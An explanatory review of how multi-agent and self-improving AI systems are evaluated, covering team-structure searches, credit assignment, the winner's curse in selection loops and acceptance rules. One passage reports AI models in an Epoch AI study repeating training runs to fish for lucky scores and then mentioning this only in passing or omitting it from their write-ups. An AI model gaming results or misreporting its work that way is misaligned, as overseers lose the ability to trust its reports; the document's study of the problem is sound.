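1. Start every link at the same probability. In the released code, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, that is 50%.
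2. Build several teams by drawing each link at random, leaving out any that would send information round in a circle.
3. Run each team on a task and score the result, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Adjust each *θ* in proportion to the team's score, by 1/*θ* if the team had the link and by −1/(1 − *θ*) if it did not. Average over the teams and repeat.

A successful team makes the links it has more likely and the links it lacks less likely, while a team that scores 0 changes nothing. If a link makes no difference to success, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out on average.

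Zhuge and colleagues mixed equal numbers of truthful agents and saboteurs, up to seven of each, and had them answer multiple-choice questions by majority vote. The group score was enough to shut out the saboteurs, but after 200 rounds the team's score had only recovered to roughly that of one truthful agent working alone. A team of seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1 points.

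On small crosswords, the share of correct words rose from 46.5% to 57.5% after ten rounds. The researchers used the same 20 puzzles for learning and evaluation. To check whether the team had simply gained more links, they also tested random links at the same density, which scored 51.0%. The remaining gap of 6.5 points is about the size of its standard error, so the experiment is weak evidence that these particular links mattered. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) later compared GPTSwarm with its own method and found that searching over links did more to cut costs than to raise scores, and that better prompts contributed more to scores.

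### Newer searches

Work in 2026 has mostly widened what a search can change. *HierFlow* (2026) splits a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search for each. *Learning to Evolve* (2026) puts roles, instructions and tools into one graph, so deleting a link can remove an agent's access to a tool.

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that 1,701 AFlow searches on 26 kinds of puzzle produced 28,568 workflows. On a navigation puzzle, workflows built from small models averaged 89.1%, while the larger GPT-5.4, which had to answer in one step, scored 10.0%. The result shows the value of working in several steps, which a single agent can also do.

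Cao and colleagues go furthest by changing the team while it works. Their agents write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and are scored on each kernel's speed relative to an expert-written version. A supervisor agent reads the team's records, works out why progress has stalled, and designs the next team. It doesn't keep a population of teams or run old and new teams side by side.

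On one kernel, the first agent kept giving up on the chip's fastest instructions because they were hard to get right. The supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" that blocked any code without them. The score dropped from 0.15 to 0.065, but the team produced its first correct kernel using those instructions. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring teams would have discarded that team. Later the supervisor separated debugging from optimisation, and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.49. The supervisor also found that three teams in a row had missed a useful recommendation in an earlier team's report, so it created a "Knowledge Integrator" to collect such findings.

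With equal token budgets, the changing team reached 0.74 of the expert version's speed and a single coding agent reached 0.51. With a larger budget, the changing team reached 1.21, faster than the expert version. Cao and colleagues also ran a fixed team of four to test whether the restructuring was responsible. The paper reports that team's result as 0.55 in one place and 0.31 in another, and is inconsistent about whether it used the same model. The fixed team also had only one run, while the changing team's result was the better of two. The changing team was faster by either figure, but the benefit of restructuring could range from modest to very large.

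### Do teams beat a single agent?

The broadest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six benchmarks in five structures, for a total of 260 combinations:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks it.
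- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between the others.

The average success rates for three of the structures were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
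| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Averaged over everything, teams changed performance by −0.3%.

A plausible explanation for the two extremes is that financial questions split naturally among agents and Minecraft crafting tasks do not. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages.

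Kim and colleagues gave all structures the same tools and prompts and tried to match their computation, but the match can't have been complete. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall, yet the single agents had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The centralised teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, which if anything gave them an advantage. The independent teams were also a weak version of that design, since even a simple vote might have improved their results.

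The paper concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but this figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. The pattern held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, though each case used only 20 tasks. In the full analysis, the effect is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. Office tasks are an exception, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 63% of them.

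*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, with every agent using GPT-4.1. Only one design beat the single agent overall, scoring 79.7% against 76.7%, and it used 27% more tokens. It lost its lead on a separate test of web research and file handling, where a design that had done poorly on the ten benchmarks came first with 46.7%, against the single agent's 37.6%. A team selected for its score on one set of tasks would therefore not have been the best choice for the other.

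Results conflict even when computation is equal. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a single agent beat a generated team by 48.0% to 40.5% on questions about long documents and by 38.0% to 33.0% on financial questions, but the team gained 39 points on tasks the researchers had made harder. In *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), optimised teams beat a single agent by 7 to 12 points on each of five models when both had the same number of turns. Teams seem to do better when tasks are harder and when the teams are better tuned, though neither study separates the two effects.

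Adding an agent can also make a team perform worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds specialist agents to a system in stages and retests it on earlier tasks. In the worst case, performance on those tasks fell by 34.7%, even though the models had not changed.

### Which member earned the score?

Suppose the team with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer fixes 30 bugs, and the researchers also test smaller versions of it:

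| Team | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 24 |
| Programmer and planner | 30 |
| Programmer and reviewer | 30 |
| All three | 30 |

Removing a member and seeing how far the score falls can understate its contribution when another member does overlapping work. Here, the planner and the reviewer prevent the same mistakes, so removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. A selection loop that dropped both as useless would lower the score by six bugs.

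The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging how many extra bugs the team fixes when each member joins, over every order in which the members could join one at a time. A planner and a reviewer without a programmer fix nothing. The programmer gets 28 and the other two get 1 each, which adds up to the team's 30. The right choice is to drop either the planner or the reviewer and keep the other, but even this fair division doesn't show that.

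It also requires testing every possible team, and ten members can form 1,024 of them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) considers the full calculation intractable and goes back to comparing the score with and without each member. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes exact values for small teams and a random sample of joining orders for larger ones, and subtracts what each agent costs to run. Having a language model rank the members and dropping the weakest requires less testing, but it replaces measurement with a model's opinion. A system called DyLAN does this, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025).

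### Selecting the reviewer

Reviewers are especially hard to credit, because their job includes stopping work that would otherwise count. Suppose a strict reviewer in the bug-fixing team sends back repairs that open security holes. The 50 automated checks don't test for security, and the extra rounds use up the budget, so the team fixes 29 bugs. A variant whose reviewer approves everything fixes 30, and the loop keeps it. Selection favours leniency even more if the score counts the repairs that the reviewer approves, because leniency then raises the score directly. Selection can therefore gradually reduce any strictness that the score doesn't reward, though this is an inference from how the loop works, not a measured result.

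Some reviewers deserve to go. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 maths problems in one team where several agents discussed an initial answer. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones. A falling score can't distinguish a reviewer that does harm from one that catches faults the tests miss. That takes a check from outside the team, which the loop can't rewrite. (Evaluators that evolve along with the agents they grade are a separate problem.)

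### Choosing individuals or choosing groups

A loop could avoid the credit problem by scoring each member on its own output and breeding from the best. Poultry breeders have long known that breeding from the most productive hens in a coop can lower the coop's total egg production. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that these hens are also the nastiest, and they peck and even cannibalise the others.

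In an invented example, nine hens share a cage, and a calm hen left in peace lays 200 eggs. A bully lays 20 more but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. In any mixed cage, a bully lays 25 more eggs than a calm hen, because she gains 20 and avoids the loss of 5 that her pecking causes the others. A breeder who picks the best layers therefore picks bullies and ends up with cages full of them, where each hen lays 200 + 20 − 40 = 180 eggs. A breeder who picks the best cages keeps the calm hens, which lay 200 each. Individual scores miss a hen's effect on others, which geneticists call her associative effect and separate from her direct effect on her own performance, as *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes.

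The American geneticist William Muir tested selection by group in an experiment published in 1996. He housed families of hens together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected each family based on how its whole cage performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then, the hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens in individual cages.

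Muir compared the selected groups with those unselected hens, so the experiment shows that selecting groups worked, but not how much worse selecting individuals would have been. In other experiments that compared the two methods directly, the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of the plant *Arabidopsis* responded to group selection but not to individual selection.

Agents differ from hens in ways that limit the analogy, though some of the differences favour agents. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and rarely move between groups, and failed groups leave no survivors. These conditions are rare in nature, but a selection loop can easily meet most of them by copying winning teams exactly and deleting losing ones. Hens also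 gain from bullying whether or not a breeder is watching, while agents gain from it only if the loop scores them individually.

However, selecting groups requires running every member to get a single score, and a useless member can survive as long as its teammates do well. Fixed bugs are also much easier to miscount than dead hens. An error like the one in the bug-fixing agent's test-running tool would raise the whole team's score, so group selection would preserve the error.

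## Why does the winning design look better than it is?

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score is unbiased. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens even without cheating or a flaw in the tests. It affects all the methods described so far that select by score, because they compare many designs and favour those near the top.

### Why the best score is too high

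Suppose two harnesses are equally good, and each gets a score that is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. Each score is right on average. If a team keeps the harness with the higher score, that score is too low only when both scores are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it is 5 points too high, so on average the winning score is 2.5 points too high. With four such harnesses, all four scores are too low only once in 16 times, and the average error rises to about 4.4 points.

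The winner's score is less inflated when the designs really differ in quality. If one harness is 12 points better than the other and luck moves each score by at most 5 points either way, the better harness always wins, and its score is right on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem for managers who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. These managers should expect disappointment even if their estimates have no bias. When three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the manager picks the best option 73% of the time. At three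 standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07. The original paper understated the shortfalls for options that differ, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, for example. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error.

Repeated runs average out an agent's luck from one attempt to the next, but the harness may still happen to suit these 50 bugs better than it suits bugs in general. This is a mild form of overfitting, in which nobody has tailored the harness to those bugs.

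### How large is the overstatement?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for a loop that scores *K* candidates in each round. It needs two inputs, both in percentage points. The true spread *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' real quality, and the noise *e* is the standard deviation of the errors in their scores. Independent spreads add as squares, so the total spread of the scores is

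*σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²)

The reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences:

*h*² = *s*² / *σ*²

The last ingredient, *κ*, is the expected value of the highest of *K* random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.5 for 100.

On average, the best of *K* candidates scores *σκ* above the average candidate. Only part of that lead is real. If real differences account for a tenth of the variance, then a high scorer's lead is on average one tenth quality and nine tenths luck. The winner's lead therefore splits into

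true advantage = *h*²*σκ*

overstatement = (1 − *h*²)*σκ*

Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority will reach their offspring.

The table shows results for four candidates whose true quality has a spread of 2 points. The noise falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves it. These noise levels are realistic for Hu and Tang's experiments.

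| Tasks | Noise *e* | Reliability *h*² | Measured lead | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 | 10% | 6.5 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 31% | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 64% | 2.6 | 1.65 | 0.9 |

With 16 tasks, the winner looks 6.5 points better than the average candidate but is only about two thirds of a point better. More tasks make the measured lead smaller and the true advantage larger. Trying more candidates increases both the true advantage and the overstatement. With 16 candidates and 16 tasks, the true advantage rises to 1.1 points and the overstatement to 10 points.

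These figures compare the winner with the other candidates in its round, not with the incumbent. If the average candidate is 7 points worse than the incumbent, a winner that is 0.65 points better than average is still a bad replacement. All the candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks, so they share any error in the incumbent's score. That shared error does not affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero if the tasks are new.

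The formula also leaves out the decision to accept a candidate. Suppose a single candidate is really 6 points worse than the incumbent and the noise is 6 points. Its score is right on average, but the loop accepts it only if it scores better than the incumbent. That happens about 16% of the time, and its score is then about 9 points too high on average. The loop therefore logs a 6-point loss as a gain of about 3 points.

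If the candidates are identical, *s* is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck. The research group Epoch AI came across this case when it tested whether AI models could invent a method for training other models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Both had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model under training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

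Epoch AI excluded the gains from reruns. At similar running times, the rest of Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement human researchers had reported in a paper neither model had seen. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Owen and Bye think the behaviour was probably reward hacking but leave open how far the models meant to cheat. An ordinary selection loop benefits from chance in the same way whenever it tries many similar variants and reports the best score.

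### The curse in self-improving loops

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops in which small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on the selection set, which is the same in every round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang held out 600 tasks of each kind to measure how good an instruction really was.

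Some runs measured every candidate on the held-out tasks, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, the first rewrite was often a real improvement because the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question." Across tasks and models, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using stronger proposers made little difference.

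The formula predicted the winner's curse quite well in these runs. The researchers repeatedly split the held-out tasks in two, picked the best rewrite of each round on one part, and measured it on the other. With 16 tasks for selection, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates was real. The predicted share was off by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 3 when the researchers used the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve. Some rewrites were catastrophically bad, which a bell curve does not allow for.

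A larger study then tested complete loops, with its hypotheses written in a dated plan before the first run. It drew the model's mistakes from a separate pool of tasks, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows loops that used the ordinary rule of accepting any higher score, usually called greedy acceptance. Each result is an average over eight runs. Inflation is the final score on the selection set minus the accuracy on held-out tasks.

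| Model and task | True gain, 16 tasks | Inflation, 16 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This is the study's firmest result, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy did not improve. It is less clear whether a larger selection set also leads to better instructions. It did on TREC, but the differences on the other tasks were small.

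A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when the search started from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the average measured gain was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Measured progress is therefore least reliable late in a search, when few real improvements are left and most of the variation between scores is luck.

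### A lucky incumbent

A design that wins by luck can keep out better ones, because its lucky score becomes the one to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Suppose the bug-fixing harness that scored 30 out of 50 would fix only 54% of bugs in general, or 27 out of 50. A new candidate that would fix 57% is better, but without similar luck it will probably fix only 28 or 29 of these 50 bugs, and the loop will reject it.

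Lock-in can also be useful, because most late rewrites are harmful and an incumbent with an inflated score keeps them out. The strength of this effect depends on how much luck the rewrites share with the incumbent, which may be a lot because they are derived from it.

The results fit this account but don't prove it. Changes that loops accepted in the first round, before they had used the selection set for any decision, overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average with 16 tasks. The model predicted 9.0, though it was off by several points in individual settings. Changes that a loop accepted later, against an incumbent it had already selected on the same tasks, overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, whereas the model would predict 9.7 if the tasks were new. An inflated incumbent would produce this pattern, because its inflation is subtracted from each challenger's measured gain. Each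 accepted change still added some inflation. The incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high on average in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in rounds 11 to 20.

It is harder to tell whether lock-in prevents real improvements. In runs that measured every candidate, only 1.7% of candidates in rounds 11 to 20 beat the incumbent on the selection set, but 16% beat it on the held-out tasks. Most of these held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, which is about the measurement error of the 600 held-out tasks, so many of the apparent missed improvements may not be real.

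Drawing new selection tasks every round would remove lock-in, since the incumbent would lose its lucky score. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 tasks. The loops accepted twice as many changes, 33 against 16, but ended with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. There were only three runs of each kind, and the loops with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates to choose from. Still, the result suggests that removing lock-in may let more harmful rewrites through, since they no longer have to beat a lucky score.

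Another remedy is to keep the tasks but run the new incumbent again. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, did this for agents that plan trips. They scored each harness as the average of four runs on 48 tasks, and after accepting a change they ran the new harness four more times before the next round. They also calculated that, with *K* candidates, run-to-run noise overstates the winner's score on average by at most the noise times √(2 ln *K*). For the 10 to 30 candidates in one of their searches, this limit is 5 to 6 points with single runs and 2.5 to 3 points with four runs. The fresh runs correct for run-to-run luck in the score the next candidates must beat, but not for any luck in the choice of the 48 tasks.

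In this case the gains were real. The final harness improved the score of the smaller of two Qwen models by 14.3 points on the selection tasks and 13.3 on 72 held-out tasks. The winner's curse is serious when real differences are small compared with the noise, but this gain was several times the noise.

### Two prompt optimisers

To find out whether the problem was peculiar to their own loops, Hu and Tang tested two established programs that search for better instructions. GEPA studies an instruction's failures, writes new versions, and returns the one with the best score on a set of validation tasks. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and then searches among them. In both cases the validation tasks serve as the selection set. The table shows the gain that each program's own scores implied and the true gain on held-out tasks, averaged over five runs:

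| Program and task | Reported, 16 tasks | True, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | True, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's validation gain was more than twice its true gain on TREC and six times its true gain on Banking77. GEPA's published results are unaffected because they come from separate test sets. The overstatement was generally larger than the formula predicts, up to 1.9 times as large, probably because a new instruction must first do well on the validation tasks to join the pool from which GEPA makes its final choice.

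GEPA's true gains were no smaller with 16 tasks than with 256. Scoring an instruction on a small set takes fewer runs, so on the same budget GEPA produced 91 instructions with 16 tasks and only 9 with 256. The extra search seems to have made up for the poorer scoring. MIPROv2 chose from the same list of instructions in both cases, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC. A small selection set can therefore be a reasonable choice when the budget is limited, as long as nobody treats the final score as a measure of the true gain.

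### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in too many lucky candidates, the simplest stricter rule is a significance test, which calculates how often luck alone would produce a result this good. For two designs that attempt the same tasks, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks where both succeed or both fail. In the bug-fixing example, the candidate scored 30 and the incumbent 27. Suppose the candidate fixed eight bugs that the incumbent missed and missed five that the incumbent fixed. If the two were equally good, each of those 13 bugs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and eight or more heads in 13 tosses come up 29% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so the loop would reject the candidate. Even a candidate that fixed three extra bugs and missed none that the incumbent fixed would fail, at 12.5%. It would need to fix five extra bugs,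 again missing none, to pass.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. Someone who checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks good will accept too many useless changes. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that allows such checks. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate at every task where the two designs get different results. The stake grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if the incumbent wins. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair at best, and by a standard theorem the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. Eight wins in a row bring the stake to 25.6, which is enough to accept the candidate, while eight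 wins and five losses leave it at 0.8.

Shawn tested this on small Qwen models solving maths problems with an editable instruction, using 40 questions for selection and 120 fresh ones to check each accepted change. In one experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which brought no gain on the fresh questions, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy about the same. In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful sentence in the instruction. PACE accepted only the removal of that sentence, while 30% to 42% of the changes greedy acceptance made brought no gain. But an ordinary significance test did just as well there. PACE's advantage was that it could stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy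 acceptance.

The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 200 useless candidates could still accept about ten of them. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails even for a single candidate if the loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or uses the same tasks in every round.

A Bayesian rule takes into account what is already known about rewrites. If most rewrites are harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck. When the errors in the candidates' scores are independent, the rule that gives the largest expected improvement in a single round accepts the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

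−*μ* × *e*² / *s*²

where *μ* is the average true effect of a rewrite. Suppose the average rewrite loses 3 points and the true spread is 2. With 256 tasks and noise of 1.5 points, the candidate must seem at least 1.7 points better than the incumbent. With 16 tasks and noise of 6 points, it must seem 27 points better. Greedy acceptance is the best rule only if the average rewrite makes no difference. The weakness of the Bayesian rule is that someone has to estimate *μ* and *s*, and Hu and Tang did so with pilot runs that scored every candidate on a large set of tasks.

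Select-then-confirm needs no such estimates. The loop picks the best candidate on half of the selection tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The luck that helped it win on the first half does not help it on the second, but each decision uses half as many tasks.

All these rules compare designs that have attempted the same tasks. Some searches, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test promising designs on more tasks than others, and a plain success rate then favours designs with short records. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) ranks designs in a related search by a cautious estimate of their success rate. It first treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the estimate of a design's true rate becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *F*. The design's rating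 is a low percentile of that distribution, such as the 5th, which the true rate has a 95% probability of exceeding.

If one design has solved 9 of 10 tasks and another has solved 80 of 100, a greedy rule picks the first because its success rate is higher (0.90 against 0.80). The cautious rule compares the 5th percentiles of the estimated success rates, so it picks the second (about 0.73 against 0.64). A design with few attempts can still win if its success rate is high enough, and further testing raises its rating if it keeps up that rate. But if every design has attempted the same number of tasks, the cautious rule ranks them in the same order as the plain success rate, so it lowers the winner's rating without changing which design wins.

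### Why didn't the stricter rules help?

Hu and Tang first tried most of these rules on single decisions, each with newly drawn tasks. With 16 tasks, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of cases, while greedy acceptance did so in 44%. It was no better at telling good changes from bad ones, since more than half of the changes it accepted were harmful. PACE had almost no effect because 16 tasks rarely provide the eight wins it needs.

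The advantage disappeared in whole runs. The table shows the true gain after 20 rounds with 16 selection tasks:

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Significance test (5%) | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayesian rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the plausible range for the Bayesian rule, from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, nearly rules out a benefit. This planned study did not include PACE or the Beta rule.

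One likely reason is that the single decisions used new tasks each time, so there was no incumbent with a lucky score. In a real loop, lock-in already blocks many harmful changes, so a stricter rule adds less. A strict rule also rejects real improvements early on, when they are common. The significance test accepted three changes across all 32 runs, while greedy acceptance took 69. This strictness did no harm on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but it gave up most of the available improvement on TREC. The Bayesian rule also depends on its pilot runs. It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

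Shawn's results appear to contradict this, but the two studies set their loops different problems. Shawn's experiments offered either no large improvement or one that was easy to detect, and a rule that accepts almost nothing does well in both cases. The TREC loops had several moderate improvements available, and a loop that refuses uncertain changes misses many of them. Greedy acceptance also damaged Shawn's weakest model, but this did not recur in Hu and Tang's planned study. A team that cares about stability may still prefer a strict rule even if it does not raise the final accuracy, because every change to a working agent is a risk.

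None of this evidence is conclusive for whole agents. Hu and Tang selected only instructions, and an agent's results vary more from run to run. By their formula, this extra variation should make the winner's curse worse if the spread in the candidates' true performance stays the same.

A team can correct the final report with few extra evaluations, whatever rule the loop uses. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent near the end of the run on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so a team often cannot tell a real improvement from none with a single check of this size. Measuring a gain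 of a few points takes a few hundred tasks.

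## How much of a measured gain is overfitting or extra computation?

According to *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), people who work on coding agents often run a benchmark, see the score move by a few points, and have no idea why. Once luck is ruled out, overfitting and extra computation are the next explanations to check.

Suppose 35 of the 50 bugs in the bug-fixing example come from the same web framework, and the proposer adds an instruction to look first in the file where that framework handles web addresses. The score goes up because the team happened to collect most of its bugs from that framework. The instruction is useless for other software and may send the agent to the wrong place.

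Extra attempts can raise a score just as easily. If an agent fixes a certain bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent fixes a bug 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts fixes it is 83%. Users may welcome the improvement, but they pay for five attempts. They also get the full 83% only if a successful attempt is always recognised.

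The usual check is a compute-matched baseline, which gives the original design as much computation as the evolved one. This requires a unit for measuring computation, such as model calls, tokens, money or hours, and a way to turn several attempts into one answer. In ordinary use, a majority vote or a model's own judgement can do this. Pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the official tests, is more generous because a user with a new bug has no official tests to identify the correct attempt.

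### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a measured gain into three parts. An AI agent does most of the analysis, and a person reviews its work in steps 2 and 3:

1. Score the original and evolved harnesses on the selection set. If the difference is not statistically significant, stop.
2. Build the compute-matched baseline. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, for example, run the original ten times on each task and combine the answers. If the evolved harness uses no more computation, the baseline is simply the original.
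3. Search the evolved harness for shortcuts, such as stored answers, rules that look for certain words in a question, and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. Disable each one with the smallest possible change and leave everything else alone.
4. Score both of these versions and calculate three differences:

*T* = *S*(compute-matched original) − *S*(original)

*O* = *S*(evolved) − *S*(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

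*G* = *S*(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − *S*(compute-matched original)

The measured gain is the sum of three parts. *T* is the gain that extra computation alone would bring, *O* is the gain from overfitting, and *G* is the rest.

Meta-Harness evolved a harness for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 48 SWE-bench tasks. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks, but the evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. The original already had two attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if either succeeded. With a third attempt, to roughly match the extra calls, the original solved about three more tasks. Those extra tasks are *T*, 23% of the gain.

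The evolved harness also warned the agent to trim any repair that added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. The proposer had derived these limits from successful and failed repairs in the selection set. Disabling the warning lost another three tasks, so *O* is also 23%. The remaining seven tasks, 54% of the gain, came from changes such as a message reporting when an edit has not changed any file. It is debatable whether the warning counts as overfitting, because short repairs are often good, but a fixed limit of 12 lines would also discourage necessary longer repairs.

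### Results on four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system. The systems were Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE. SkillOpt edits only a document of written advice, while AHE, from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can edit prompts, tools and memory. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half the gain in 14 of the 21.

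These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Averaging the published results separately for each one gives:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting *O* | Extra computation *T* | Remainder *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research maths) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
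| SWE-bench (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

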